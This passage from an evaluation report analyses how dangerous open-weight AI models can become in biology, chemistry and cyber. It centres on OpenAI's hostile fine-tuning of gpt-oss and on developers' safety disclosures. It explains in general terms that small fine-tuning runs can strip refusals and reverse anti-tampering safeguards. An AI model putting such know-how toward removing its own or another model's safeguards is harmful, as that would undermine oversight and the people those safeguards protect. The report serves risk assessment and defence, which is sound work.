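Trained biologists can put a precise question to a model and recognise a wrong answer, so a difference in test scores should translate more directly into a difference in help for them. SecureBio judged that GPT-5.5's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern, even though the model usually kept its answers to dangerous questions general. WCB, with its research problems for rare specialists, is the most relevant of the four written tests for such users. The open-weight models trailed GPT-5.5 by the most on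 this test, though the gap was only 5 points and the scores came from different markers.

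## Capability after hostile fine-tuning

The biology scores above come from models largely as their developers released them, but anyone with the weights can train a model further. The relevant capability of an open-weight model is therefore the most a skilled adversary could train it to do. Evaluators call this its worst-case capability, and it can be far higher than the model's scores at release suggest.

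The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by Concordia AI and Z.ai, recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. Under the framework, evaluators can test a closed model as its provider runs it, with monitoring and refusal training in place.

Few attackers have such resources, but that gives limited protection. Tse and colleagues divide users into four groups: ordinary users who rely on published tools, skilled developers who can adjust a model on one machine, professional teams that can retrain it fully, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. If one capable team publishes its modified weights, everyone else can download them without repeating the difficult work. According to the second key update to the *International AI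 Safety Report 2025* (2025), people had already fine-tuned many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

Hostile fine-tuning can make a model willing to use abilities it already has, or it can give the model new ones. Suppose a model is asked 100 hazardous questions, refuses 50 and answers 30 of the other 50 correctly. If it would do equally well on the questions it refused, removing the refusals would raise its score to 60 without adding any new ability. Further training in the subject might then raise the score to 70, and only those last 10 points would reflect new ability.

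Removing refusals takes few resources. The same update reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse even techniques designed to make models resist such tampering. Adding skill requires suitable problems, a reliable way to grade the answers, computing power and people who know how to train models. A company that trains a model for ordinary science or network defence may also accidentally raise the model's hazardous capability.

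A test of the released model can miss both effects. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. This method may become more misleading as models grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous capability with and without safeguards is wider in larger models.

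Evaluators can instead carry out the hostile training themselves. Tse and colleagues describe the result as a tighter upper bound on what outsiders could extract. Strictly, a training run shows only that the model can do at least that well. The result is an upper bound only if the testers are at least as good at this kind of training as any likely attacker. An AI company testing its own model is well placed to meet that condition, and OpenAI relied on this when it tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025.

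### What OpenAI did to gpt-oss-120b

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget that might reach seven figures in dollars. They assumed it could not build an equivalent model from scratch. This assumption depends more on expertise than on money. OpenAI reports that the model's training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour, also a seven-figure sum.

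OpenAI mainly used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which cut its refusal rate on them to nearly 0% without harming its general ability. It then trained separate versions for biology and cyber.

OpenAI trained the biology version on questions in biology and chemistry, laboratory procedures with errors introduced by o3, a closed OpenAI model, and research tasks that required web browsing. OpenAI then gave it four tests. One has multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which is practical knowledge that people rarely write down. Another requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench,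 which OpenAI built for the study, uses procedures that scientists wrote from their own work and that are not available online.

The paper presents most of these scores in charts. The percentages below come from third-party notes on the paper, which share its title, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and may contain small transcription errors. Each column adds one change to the previous one.

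| Test | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Browser added | Biology training added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Long answers | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 |

The released model scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals, the model scored 62.5%, so testing only the released version would have missed most of what it could do. The released model had seldom refused on the other three tests, so removing refusals changed little there. Once the model had a browser, the extra biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points per test. Most of OpenAI's gain therefore came from removing refusals and adding a search tool, both of which an attacker could do for much less than a seven-figure sum.

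The next table compares the fully fine-tuned model with o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528 (the May 2025 update of R1), Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals and gave it a browser. The three open-weight models had no browser and no extra training, but OpenAI worked around their refusals.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | o3 | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2 | Qwen 3 | Expert baseline |
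|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 75.7 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 80 |
| Long answers | 71.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 36.4 |

### Why cyber training helped so little

OpenAI trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles solved by finding a hidden phrase. The model worked on an isolated computer with standard security tools and a browser that blocked sites containing solutions. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

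Training made little difference. On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the gap was within the margin of error. OpenAI puts its score 3 percentage points below o3's. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 tries. On five small cyber ranges, four of them easy, every model scored 0% unaided. The paper reports some success with hints, while the model card reports none.

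Wallace and colleagues explain convincingly why fine-tuning did little for cyber capability. Unlike in biology, the original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser also added almost nothing, because the model ignored it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in how the model worked, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on this kind of work, and training on a few hundred security puzzles did not fix these weaknesses.

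More attempts helped, but slowly. To estimate how many would be needed, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α is lower when the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and ten attempts at 10% each give a 65% chance of success, as in the Kimi K3 example. If α is 0.5, the chance is only 28%. Based on the paper's fit, gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

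### Whether the fine-tuned model was below High

OpenAI reasoned that the fine-tuned model was below the High threshold because it was less capable than o3, which was also below the threshold. In cyber, this conclusion is sound for the model as OpenAI tested it, because a model that cannot complete an easy cyber range unaided is far from automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

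The biology case is weaker because o3's lead comes almost entirely from two tests of laboratory troubleshooting, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. The models were about level on tacit knowledge and long answers. On tacit knowledge, the fine-tuned model leads by one point in the paper's text but trails by about one point in the transcription. o3 led by 11 points on ProtocolQA, but with 108 questions each score has a standard error of 4 or 5 points. On TroubleshootingBench, the models were compared on 52 questions, so the standard error is about 6 points, similar to o3's lead.

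SecureBio's outside tests did not reproduce the gap. The table again follows the transcription.

| Test | gpt-oss, refusals removed | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | o3 | DeepSeek R1 | R1-based system with browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 48.7 | 53.6 | 49.0 | 44.1 | 50.6 |
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 47.9 | 48.8 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 44.3 |
| WCB (research problems) | 42.0 | 47.9 | 54.8 | 26.7 | 43.1 |
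| Average | 46.2 | 50.1 | 50.4 | 37.9 | 46.0 |

The table omits SecureBio's results on the text-only part of VCT because the transcribed figures are probably unreliable. The transcription has no o3 score for this part and lists the fine-tuned model at 36.4%, below the 42.2% it scored with only its refusals removed. Including these figures would cut the model's average lead over the R1-based system to about 1 point, but the paper reports a lead of 3 to 5 points.

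Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that, on average, the fine-tuned model performed similarly to o3 on SecureBio's tests. According to OpenAI, SecureBio still rated the model below o3 in overall reliability and depth after a wider assessment that included tasks for agents and manual probing. The model therefore seems to have been about as good as o3 at written biology questions but less dependable in extended work.

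That leaves little margin, because o3 was near the threshold. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time. OpenAI also already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product from July 2025, as High in biology.

The fine-tuned model's shortfall against human experts is better evidence that it was below High. It scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, where the expert baseline is 54%, and the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points. But the High threshold concerns meaningful help to novices, and a model that correctly diagnoses about a quarter of failed experiments might still help someone who could diagnose none. Whether that help would count as High depends on how OpenAI translates its written threshold into scores, which it has not published.

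### Whether the release advanced open-weight capability

OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to openly available biological capability but did not substantially advance it. The fine-tuned model led the best open-weight comparator by about 1 point on tacit knowledge, 4 on ProtocolQA and 7 on TroubleshootingBench, and trailed it by 5 on long answers. Wallace and colleagues describe the TroubleshootingBench lead as statistically significant.

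The comparison favours gpt-oss, since only gpt-oss had a browser and extra training. This makes it more credible that gpt-oss added little capability, because the other models would probably have scored higher with the same treatment. When none of the four models has a browser and gpt-oss has only had its refusals removed, it leads only on TroubleshootingBench, by about 5 points. The results support the claim that gpt-oss added little better than the claim that it added nothing.

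The findings also depended on timing. OpenAI initially compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out. OpenAI added both models to its own tests partway through and relied on them to conclude that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the field. Because of the moving baseline described above, the same model would have seemed to add more a few weeks earlier. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small advances could bring open-weight models to High or Critical capability.

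The study did not test the same claim for cyber, where it made comparisons only with o3. CAISI's later CVE-Bench results suggest that gpt-oss may have been an advance there, since it scored about 6 points higher than the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1. gpt-oss is also much smaller than R1 or Kimi K2, so it is easier to run and retrain. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors their scores leave out.

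### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked three outside parties to examine the method before release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. METR published an account of its part in October 2025. METR's task was to help determine whether a malicious actor could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b past OpenAI's thresholds. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

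OpenAI first showed METR an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts of test runs. The draft's preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had gone through the same hostile training, so METR was reviewing the method before it saw how gpt-oss responded. OpenAI also limited recommendations to changes it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which ruled out slow work such as a laboratory trial.

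METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By its own count, OpenAI carried out eight, including five of the urgent ones. The changes affected the results as well as the wording:

- OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and reran every model.
- It added the training data with deliberate errors in laboratory procedures, because the original biology data had little resembling ProtocolQA.
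- It reported scores with refusals removed, so that readers could separate unwillingness from inability.
- It set out the adversary's assumed expertise, data and computing budget.
- It showed how scores changed with more computation at the time of use, although METR credits it with doing so for only one evaluation.

METR considers the remaining urgent recommendation only partly addressed. It had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, including which expert baselines the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it registered them. Outsiders can therefore check that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on particular tests, but not that either model was below High.

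The review was not fully independent. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says that its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. The deleted passage concerned the criteria for High, the point that remained unresolved.

OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and declined three that reviewers had called urgent. One was to apply stronger agent software to every test. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the threshold decision because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information. The third was to measure what someone could achieve by using a closed model for most of a project and an open-weight model wherever the closed one refused. OpenAI answered that closed models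 rarely refuse its harmless substitute tasks, so the test would reveal little. That is a fair objection to the proposed test, but the study still does not measure the danger of combining models.

METR also notes a route to greater capability that OpenAI's threat model leaves out. A biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and publish the new weights. An attacker could then start from a much more capable model without paying for that training.

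### Why the result has aged

The finding was about one model in August 2025. Its weights have not changed since, but what people can do with them may have. OpenAI ran the model with simple software around it, and Wallace and colleagues mention earlier work in which systems that track progress and divide tasks among several agents did better. Many of the cyber failures involved poor time management and misuse of tools, which better software might partly correct. Somebody could add such software to gpt-oss today without retraining it.

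Hostile training has probably become easier too. OpenAI used o3 to write faulty laboratory procedures for the model to practise on, and an unreleased forerunner of o3 to produce successful attempts at cyber tasks for it to imitate. In 2025, few outsiders had full control of an equally strong model. Outsiders can now download models that beat o3's 2025 scores on some of the same biology tests and use them to generate training material. But imitation did little to improve the model's cyber performance, so stronger models to imitate may not help much unless the model being trained is also stronger.

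OpenAI's 2025 result is now dated, mainly because base models have improved. In Reflection's tests of November 2026, Kimi K3, with no hostile training and no browser, scored more than 10 points above the fine-tuned gpt-oss on MBCT and about 6 points above it on HPCT. It beat o3's 2025 scores by 11 or 12 points on both. The MBCT comparison is more reliable, because the HPCT questions may have changed between the 2025 and 2026 tests. An ordinary 2026 release therefore appears to do better on these tests than the model OpenAI deliberately made dangerous in 2025. In cyber, K3 has completed a 32-step attack, whereas every model in OpenAI's study failed even the easy cyber ranges unaided.

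OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that is now also dated. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. If a developer compared a new open-weight model with GPT-5.6 Sol, a lower score would not show that the open-weight model was below High.

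Nobody can work out K3's worst-case capability by adding the gains OpenAI got from fine-tuning gpt-oss. K3 might gain less because Moonshot has already brought out more of its ability, or it might gain more because a stronger model can make better use of specialist training. Fine-tuning a very large model also costs more, and Tse and colleagues argue that this concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But the cost is an obstacle to others only until one of those actors publishes the fine-tuned model.

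Comparable tests of 2026 models are hard to find. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that hostile fine-tuning may recover abilities that data filtering was meant to prevent, but it tested specialised models of biological sequences rather than general-purpose language models. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, but they do not mention fine-tuning in their account of the security partners' evaluation of GLM-5.3.

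They also recommend new tests whenever a developer materially changes the training data, architecture, tools or form of release. That rule would not catch a model that becomes more dangerous because outsiders build better software for it. To catch that, developers would need to retest weights they had already released. They could no longer withdraw the weights, but defenders would learn what to prepare for, and other developers would have a baseline for judging how much their own releases would add.

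## What developers' release documents measured

Developers usually publish the weights with either a model card, which briefly describes the model, its test scores and its limits, or a longer technical report. These documents may report how capable the model is in biology, chemistry and cyber, how often it refuses requests in those areas, or nothing about them. OpenAI's documents for gpt-oss are unusual in reporting capability after hostile fine-tuning.

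### Meta's uplift studies of Llama 3

Meta released its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in July 2024. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports two uplift studies, which compared how people performed with and without the model.

For the cyber study, 62 Meta employees volunteered, 31 with offensive security experience and 31 novices. They first attempted a simulated hacking challenge using only the internet, then a different one, which Meta considered about equally difficult, using the internet and the 405B model. Meta compared how many phases of each attack people completed and found no significant uplift in either group.

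The study had no separate control group. Everyone worked without the model first, so the model's effect can't be separated from the effects of practice, tiredness and any difference between the two challenges. A slightly harder second challenge, for example, could have hidden a real benefit. Giving half the volunteers the model in the first stage would have largely solved the problem.

The size of the study also limits what its result can rule out. In a before-and-after comparison of n people, the smallest average gain that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

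2.8 × s ÷ √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the individual changes, a measure of how much they vary from person to person. For 31 novices, the formula gives about half of s. If s was 30 percentage points of the attack, the study would usually have detected an average gain of 15 points, but would have detected a gain of 5 points only about 15% of the time. Its null result is therefore fair evidence that Llama 3 did not help novices greatly, but weak evidence that it did not help them at all.

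The chemical and biological study had a better design. Teams of two spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some scientific or operational experience. The control teams had only the internet, while the rest also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. Specialists then marked the plans on criteria including accuracy, detail and likelihood of success.

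Meta again found no significant uplift, either overall or when it analysed the biological and chemical scenarios separately. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of contributing to biological or chemical attacks. The separate chemical result is valuable because later developers have published little about chemistry.

The paper does not give the number of teams, the average scores or a confidence interval. Meta mentions an analysis to check that the sample was large enough, but without these figures readers cannot tell how large an effect the study could have missed. With ten teams in each condition, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average team with Llama 3 did better than about 89% of the control teams. With 40 teams in each, that threshold would fall to about 73%. The separate results for biology and chemistry are weaker evidence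 still, since each uses only part of the sample.

Both studies measured how much the model helped people, which is the right thing to measure. But the participants had only a few hours, and neither study tested a version that an adversary had trained further. Reflection's small trial with Beam is one of the few later attempts to measure this help for an open-weight release.

### What Meta has published since

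Meta's April 2025 model card for Llama 4 gives less evidence. It describes expert-designed tests of whether the model could help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack, but reports no scores or findings from them. For cyber, it describes test challenges in automating attacks and in finding and exploiting software flaws. Meta concludes that the models do not introduce a risk that could plausibly lead to catastrophic cyber outcomes. This is a finding about capability, but the card gives no results that readers could use to check it.

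In October 2026 Meta released an 816-billion-parameter model, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta says it gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be public, and that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It also says it tested the model under its own framework for the most severe risks, and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

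Meta did not explain in the announcement what meeting the thresholds involved. The model may have scored below a set level of dangerous capability, or Meta may have judged the remaining risk acceptable with the safeguards in place. Only a finding of low capability would still hold if someone removed the safeguards.

Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". Meta cannot withdraw the weights it has already released if an outside expert finds a serious error in that report.

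The release also supports further training of the model. On the day of the release, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), from the project behind the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, announced tools for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. People are therefore likely to use modified versions as well as the one Meta tested.

Meta released Muse Glimmer, its smaller open-weight model, in August. The model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists chemical and biological, cyber, and loss-of-control risks, and rates chemical and biological risk no higher than "Moderate". This rating is more useful than none, but without the underlying scores, readers cannot compare it with OpenAI's High or Anthropic's CB-1.

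### How OpenAI separated capability from refusal

The gpt-oss model card reports refusals and capabilities separately. OpenAI tested whether the released models produced forbidden content, including when users tried known tricks for getting around refusals, and found that they performed about as well as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. It also reported what the models could do in biology and cyber, and based its threshold decision on those capability results.

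OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be harmful in the two categories of its framework where it thought such training could plausibly bring the model to High capability. It did not do this for the third category, AI self-improvement.

All five tests that the card lists under "Biological and Chemical" capability are about biology or biological threats.

The card also shows how much a finding of low capability can depend on the choice of human baseline.

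| Test | Human baseline | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 40%, average human score | All above |
| Tacit knowledge | 63%, 80th-percentile expert | All above |
| Tacit knowledge | 80%, expert consensus | All below |
| ProtocolQA | 42%, median expert | All below |
| ProtocolQA | 54%, expert consensus | All below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4%, 80th-percentile expert | All below |

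OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert as its indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench. If it had applied that threshold to tacit knowledge, every model it tested would have passed, but none passed when measured against the experts' consensus. The evidence for low capability therefore comes mainly from the two tests of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, where the models fell below every baseline in the card. Readers can work this out from the baselines OpenAI published, but they cannot do the same for Llama 4.

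### Documents that measured only refusals

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025. That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on the model by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a long safety report in the supplementary material. They tested R1 on public and in-house sets of unsafe prompts, in many languages and against attempts to get around its refusals. They rated its built-in safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and rated it higher when a separate system screened conversations for risk.

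Guo and colleagues warned that R1's reasoning could make dangerous plans more workable, and that further training could weaken the model's safeguards. These are concerns about capability, but the tests measured only whether R1 produced unsafe content. The screening system protects DeepSeek's own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run R1 without it.

In its July 2025 technical report for Kimi K2, Moonshot similarly measured how often the model gave safe answers to automated adversarial prompts on subjects that included chemical and biological weapons and cybercrime. A high pass rate could mean that the model refused, or that it gave a harmless answer because it did not know a harmful one.

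Refusal rates are a poor guide to the risk of releasing weights, as an invented example shows. Two models each receive 100 hazardous questions. The cautious model refuses 98 of them but could answer 70% correctly. The permissive model refuses 20 but could answer only 30% correctly. In this example, neither model is more likely to refuse the questions it could answer.

| | Correct answers as released | Correct answers with refusals removed |
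|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 1.4 | 70 |
| Permissive model | 24 | 30 |

The cautious model gives much less help than the permissive one as released, but more than twice as much with refusals removed. A developer that published only the refusal rates would make the more dangerous weights look safer. Refusals actually hid ability in the gpt-oss long-answer test described earlier.

Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's closed Muse Spark had a 98% refusal rate on one benchmark related to biological weapons. This is useful evidence for a closed model, because users cannot retrain the model and the developer can watch for people who keep trying.

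Refusals still have some value after an open release, because they deter people who would not bother to modify the model. Many people also use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can add their own filters. Several such companies offered Muse Spark Open on the day it came out. A refusal rate is therefore reasonable evidence about casual misuse of the unmodified model, but it is almost no evidence of what a determined person could do with the weights, which is the main concern in the hazard domains.

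FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both beneficial and harmful applications. Scale AI developed it with CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI, and it tests both models' ability to answer and their willingness to do so. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question was dual-use, and their willingness did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

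The published summary does not compare open-weight models with closed ones in chemistry. But Scale is keeping the test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Open-weight developers could fill one of the largest gaps in their release documents by reporting scores on such a test.

### Documents that report nothing on hazards

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives extensive results for mathematics, coding, general knowledge and multilingual ability. It has no tests of biological, chemical or cyber risk, and no refusal rates.

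Moonshot's model card for Kimi K2.5, reproduced on Hugging Face, has no safety section, but its coding benchmarks include a result on CyberGym, a cyber test. In CyberGym, a model receives a description of a known software flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it.

| Model | CyberGym score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 50.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 41.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 39.9 |
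| DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | 17.3 |

K2.5 scored about 9 points below Claude Opus 4.5 and more than twice as high as the other open-weight model in the comparison. Both gaps would be relevant to a risk assessment, but Moonshot presented the figures in a coding table to promote the model and did not point out either gap. The comparison is rough because Moonshot ran the Gemini and DeepSeek tests itself, and the Claude score comes from a setting without extended reasoning.

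CyberGym scores also go out of date quickly. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a news digest from DeepLearning.AI, reported that a multi-agent system from Microsoft had reached 96% on the benchmark by the summer of 2026. That system used closed models and purpose-built software, so the result does not show what K2.5 could do with similar software.

The absence of test results from a release document is not evidence that a model is harmless or untested. The developer may have kept the results private or published them elsewhere. Moonshot, for example, also wrote a technical report for K2.5, separate from the model card. European law does not require full publication. The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose this risk must evaluate them, but they report mainly to regulators.

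Chinese developers' release practices are changing, at least in cyber. Outsiders tested both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 before the weights came out. K3 also came with a 47-page technical report, and Moonshot's documentation for Kimi K3.1 Pro has a section on cyber. These steps provide little information about biology or chemistry capability.

### What documents for closed models add

Meta's documents for its closed Muse Spark models show what the company reports when it does not release the weights. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and judges the remaining risk acceptable for use within the company's assistant, Meta AI. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (June 2026) has separate sections on chemical and biological capability and on the safeguards against it. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*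 also describes how Meta made its decision and how it protects the weights from theft.

Meta's reasoning in these documents often holds only if the model stays closed and under Meta's control. In the June report, for example, Meta cites very strong refusals on hazardous chemistry and biology, then writes, "We therefore release Muse Spark Contemplating within Meta AI."

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, the launch announcement for the first model in the family, gives a different safety argument for each domain. In chemistry and biology, Meta relied on refusals, filtered training data and guardrails around the model. In cyber, Meta found that the model lacked the autonomous ability to carry out the threats considered. If Meta had released the weights, the cyber argument would still have applied, provided tests showed that further training did not give the model that ability. Much of the chemical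 and biological argument would have failed, because users could have removed the refusals and run the model without the guardrails.

*System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an uplift trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The internet-only group's plans scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for plans written with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for those written with Claude Opus 4, about 2.5 times the internet-only score. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached a level that called for stronger protections, so it released the model with them.

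Comparing Llama 3's null result with Opus 4's positive one does not show how far apart the two models are, because the tests used different tasks, time limits and marking, and the models came out ten months apart. Meta reported only that it found no significant effect, whereas Anthropic published average scores for every group, which show the size of the effect.

The table summarises what each document reports. A dash means that it contains nothing relevant.

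| Document | Hazard domains | Kind of test | Comparator | Hostile fine-tuning | Outside review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 paper, 2024 | Biology, chemistry, cyber | Uplift studies | People with the internet only | – | Specialists helped with the chemical and biological study | Low risk |
| Llama 4 card, 2025 | Biology, chemistry, cyber | Tests described without scores | Similar models, in cyber | – | – | No plausible catastrophic cyber risk |
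| gpt-oss card, 2025 | Biology, cyber | Knowledge, troubleshooting, autonomous tasks; refusals separately | o3, open-weight models, experts | Yes | SecureBio, METR, Daniel Kang | Below High |
| DeepSeek-R1 paper, 2025 | Unsafe content in general | Refusals | Other models | – | Journal peer review | Moderate safety level |
| Qwen3 report, 2025 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 card, 2026 | Cyber, listed as coding | One benchmark | Open-weight and closed models | – | – | – |
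| Muse Spark Open announcement, 2026 | "The most severe risks" | No hazard scores | – | – | – | Met Meta's thresholds |
| Claude Opus 4 card (closed), 2025 | Biology, cyber | Knowledge, autonomous tasks, uplift trial | People with the internet only, earlier models | No, but tested without safeguards | AISI and CAISI | Released with stronger safeguards |

Open-weight developers could do most of what the Anthropic row lists. They could publish capability scores with refusals removed, compare them with those of current closed models, and invite outside testers in before release. An uplift trial costs more, but Meta ran two in 2024. Open-weight developers cannot match Anthropic's final step, which is to release a highly capable model behind safeguards that the company can monitor and improve. An open-weight developer whose tests gave the same result as Anthropic's would have to withhold the weights,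 reduce the model's abilities or accept the risk.

That difference gives open-weight developers a reason to test more thoroughly, because their case for release depends almost entirely on a finding of low capability. It also gives them an incentive not to look very hard for dangerous capabilities, because a worrying result can prevent the release, whereas a closed developer can respond by adding safeguards.

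### The reasons developers give

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues for releasing advanced models without relying on central control. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argues that concentrating powerful AI in a few institutions is itself dangerous. According to InfoCom's *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026), a Greek report on the essay, he wants policy on biological and chemical threats to focus on the physical production and distribution of dangerous materials, and on developing treatments faster. He also proposes giving governments early versions of models during training so that they can find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Meta plans independent oversight of its release decisions.

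Controls on materials would help regardless of what happens to model weights, and they may stop people whom a model's refusals would not. A government that relies on these controls still needs capability tests, because it has to know which obstacles AI has already lowered and how quickly treatments would have to arrive.

Meta released Muse Spark Open with open weights but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as reasons, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta does not say how capable a model would have to be in biology, chemistry or cyber before the company kept it closed on security grounds.

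## Whether general benchmark parity carries over to hazardous tasks

Release documents usually give many general benchmark scores and few hazard scores, so people often infer the second from the first. The reasoning goes:

1. Hazardous tasks draw on general skills, such as reasoning, programming, scientific knowledge and keeping to a plan.
2. General benchmarks measure those skills.
3. So an open-weight model that equals a closed model on general benchmarks is about equally capable in biology, chemistry and cyber.

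Inferring parity on hazardous tasks from parity on general benchmarks requires three premises. The first is that hazardous capability increases with general capability, in which case hazard scores should rise with general scores across many models. The second, which needs evidence, is that models do as well on tests their developers have not seen as on well-known public ones. The third is that hazardous tasks require little beyond general skills. It could be false even if the first two are true, just as two chemistry graduates can have identical marks although only one has worked in a laboratory. Checking the third premise requires general and hazard scores for the same models, and few evaluators publish both.

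### How closely hazard scores follow general ability

The usual evidence for the first premise comes from *Safetywashing*, in which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) reduced the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks to one capability score per model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that separates the models most. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. They then ranked the models by capability score and by their results on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

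Models' WMDP scores correlated with their general capability scores at 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cyber. (Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they count a high WMDP score as a bad safety result.) GPQA, an ordinary test of graduate-level science, had a lower correlation of 0.777 with the same capability scores. In 2024, general ability therefore predicted models' hazardous knowledge at least as well as it predicted their GPQA scores.

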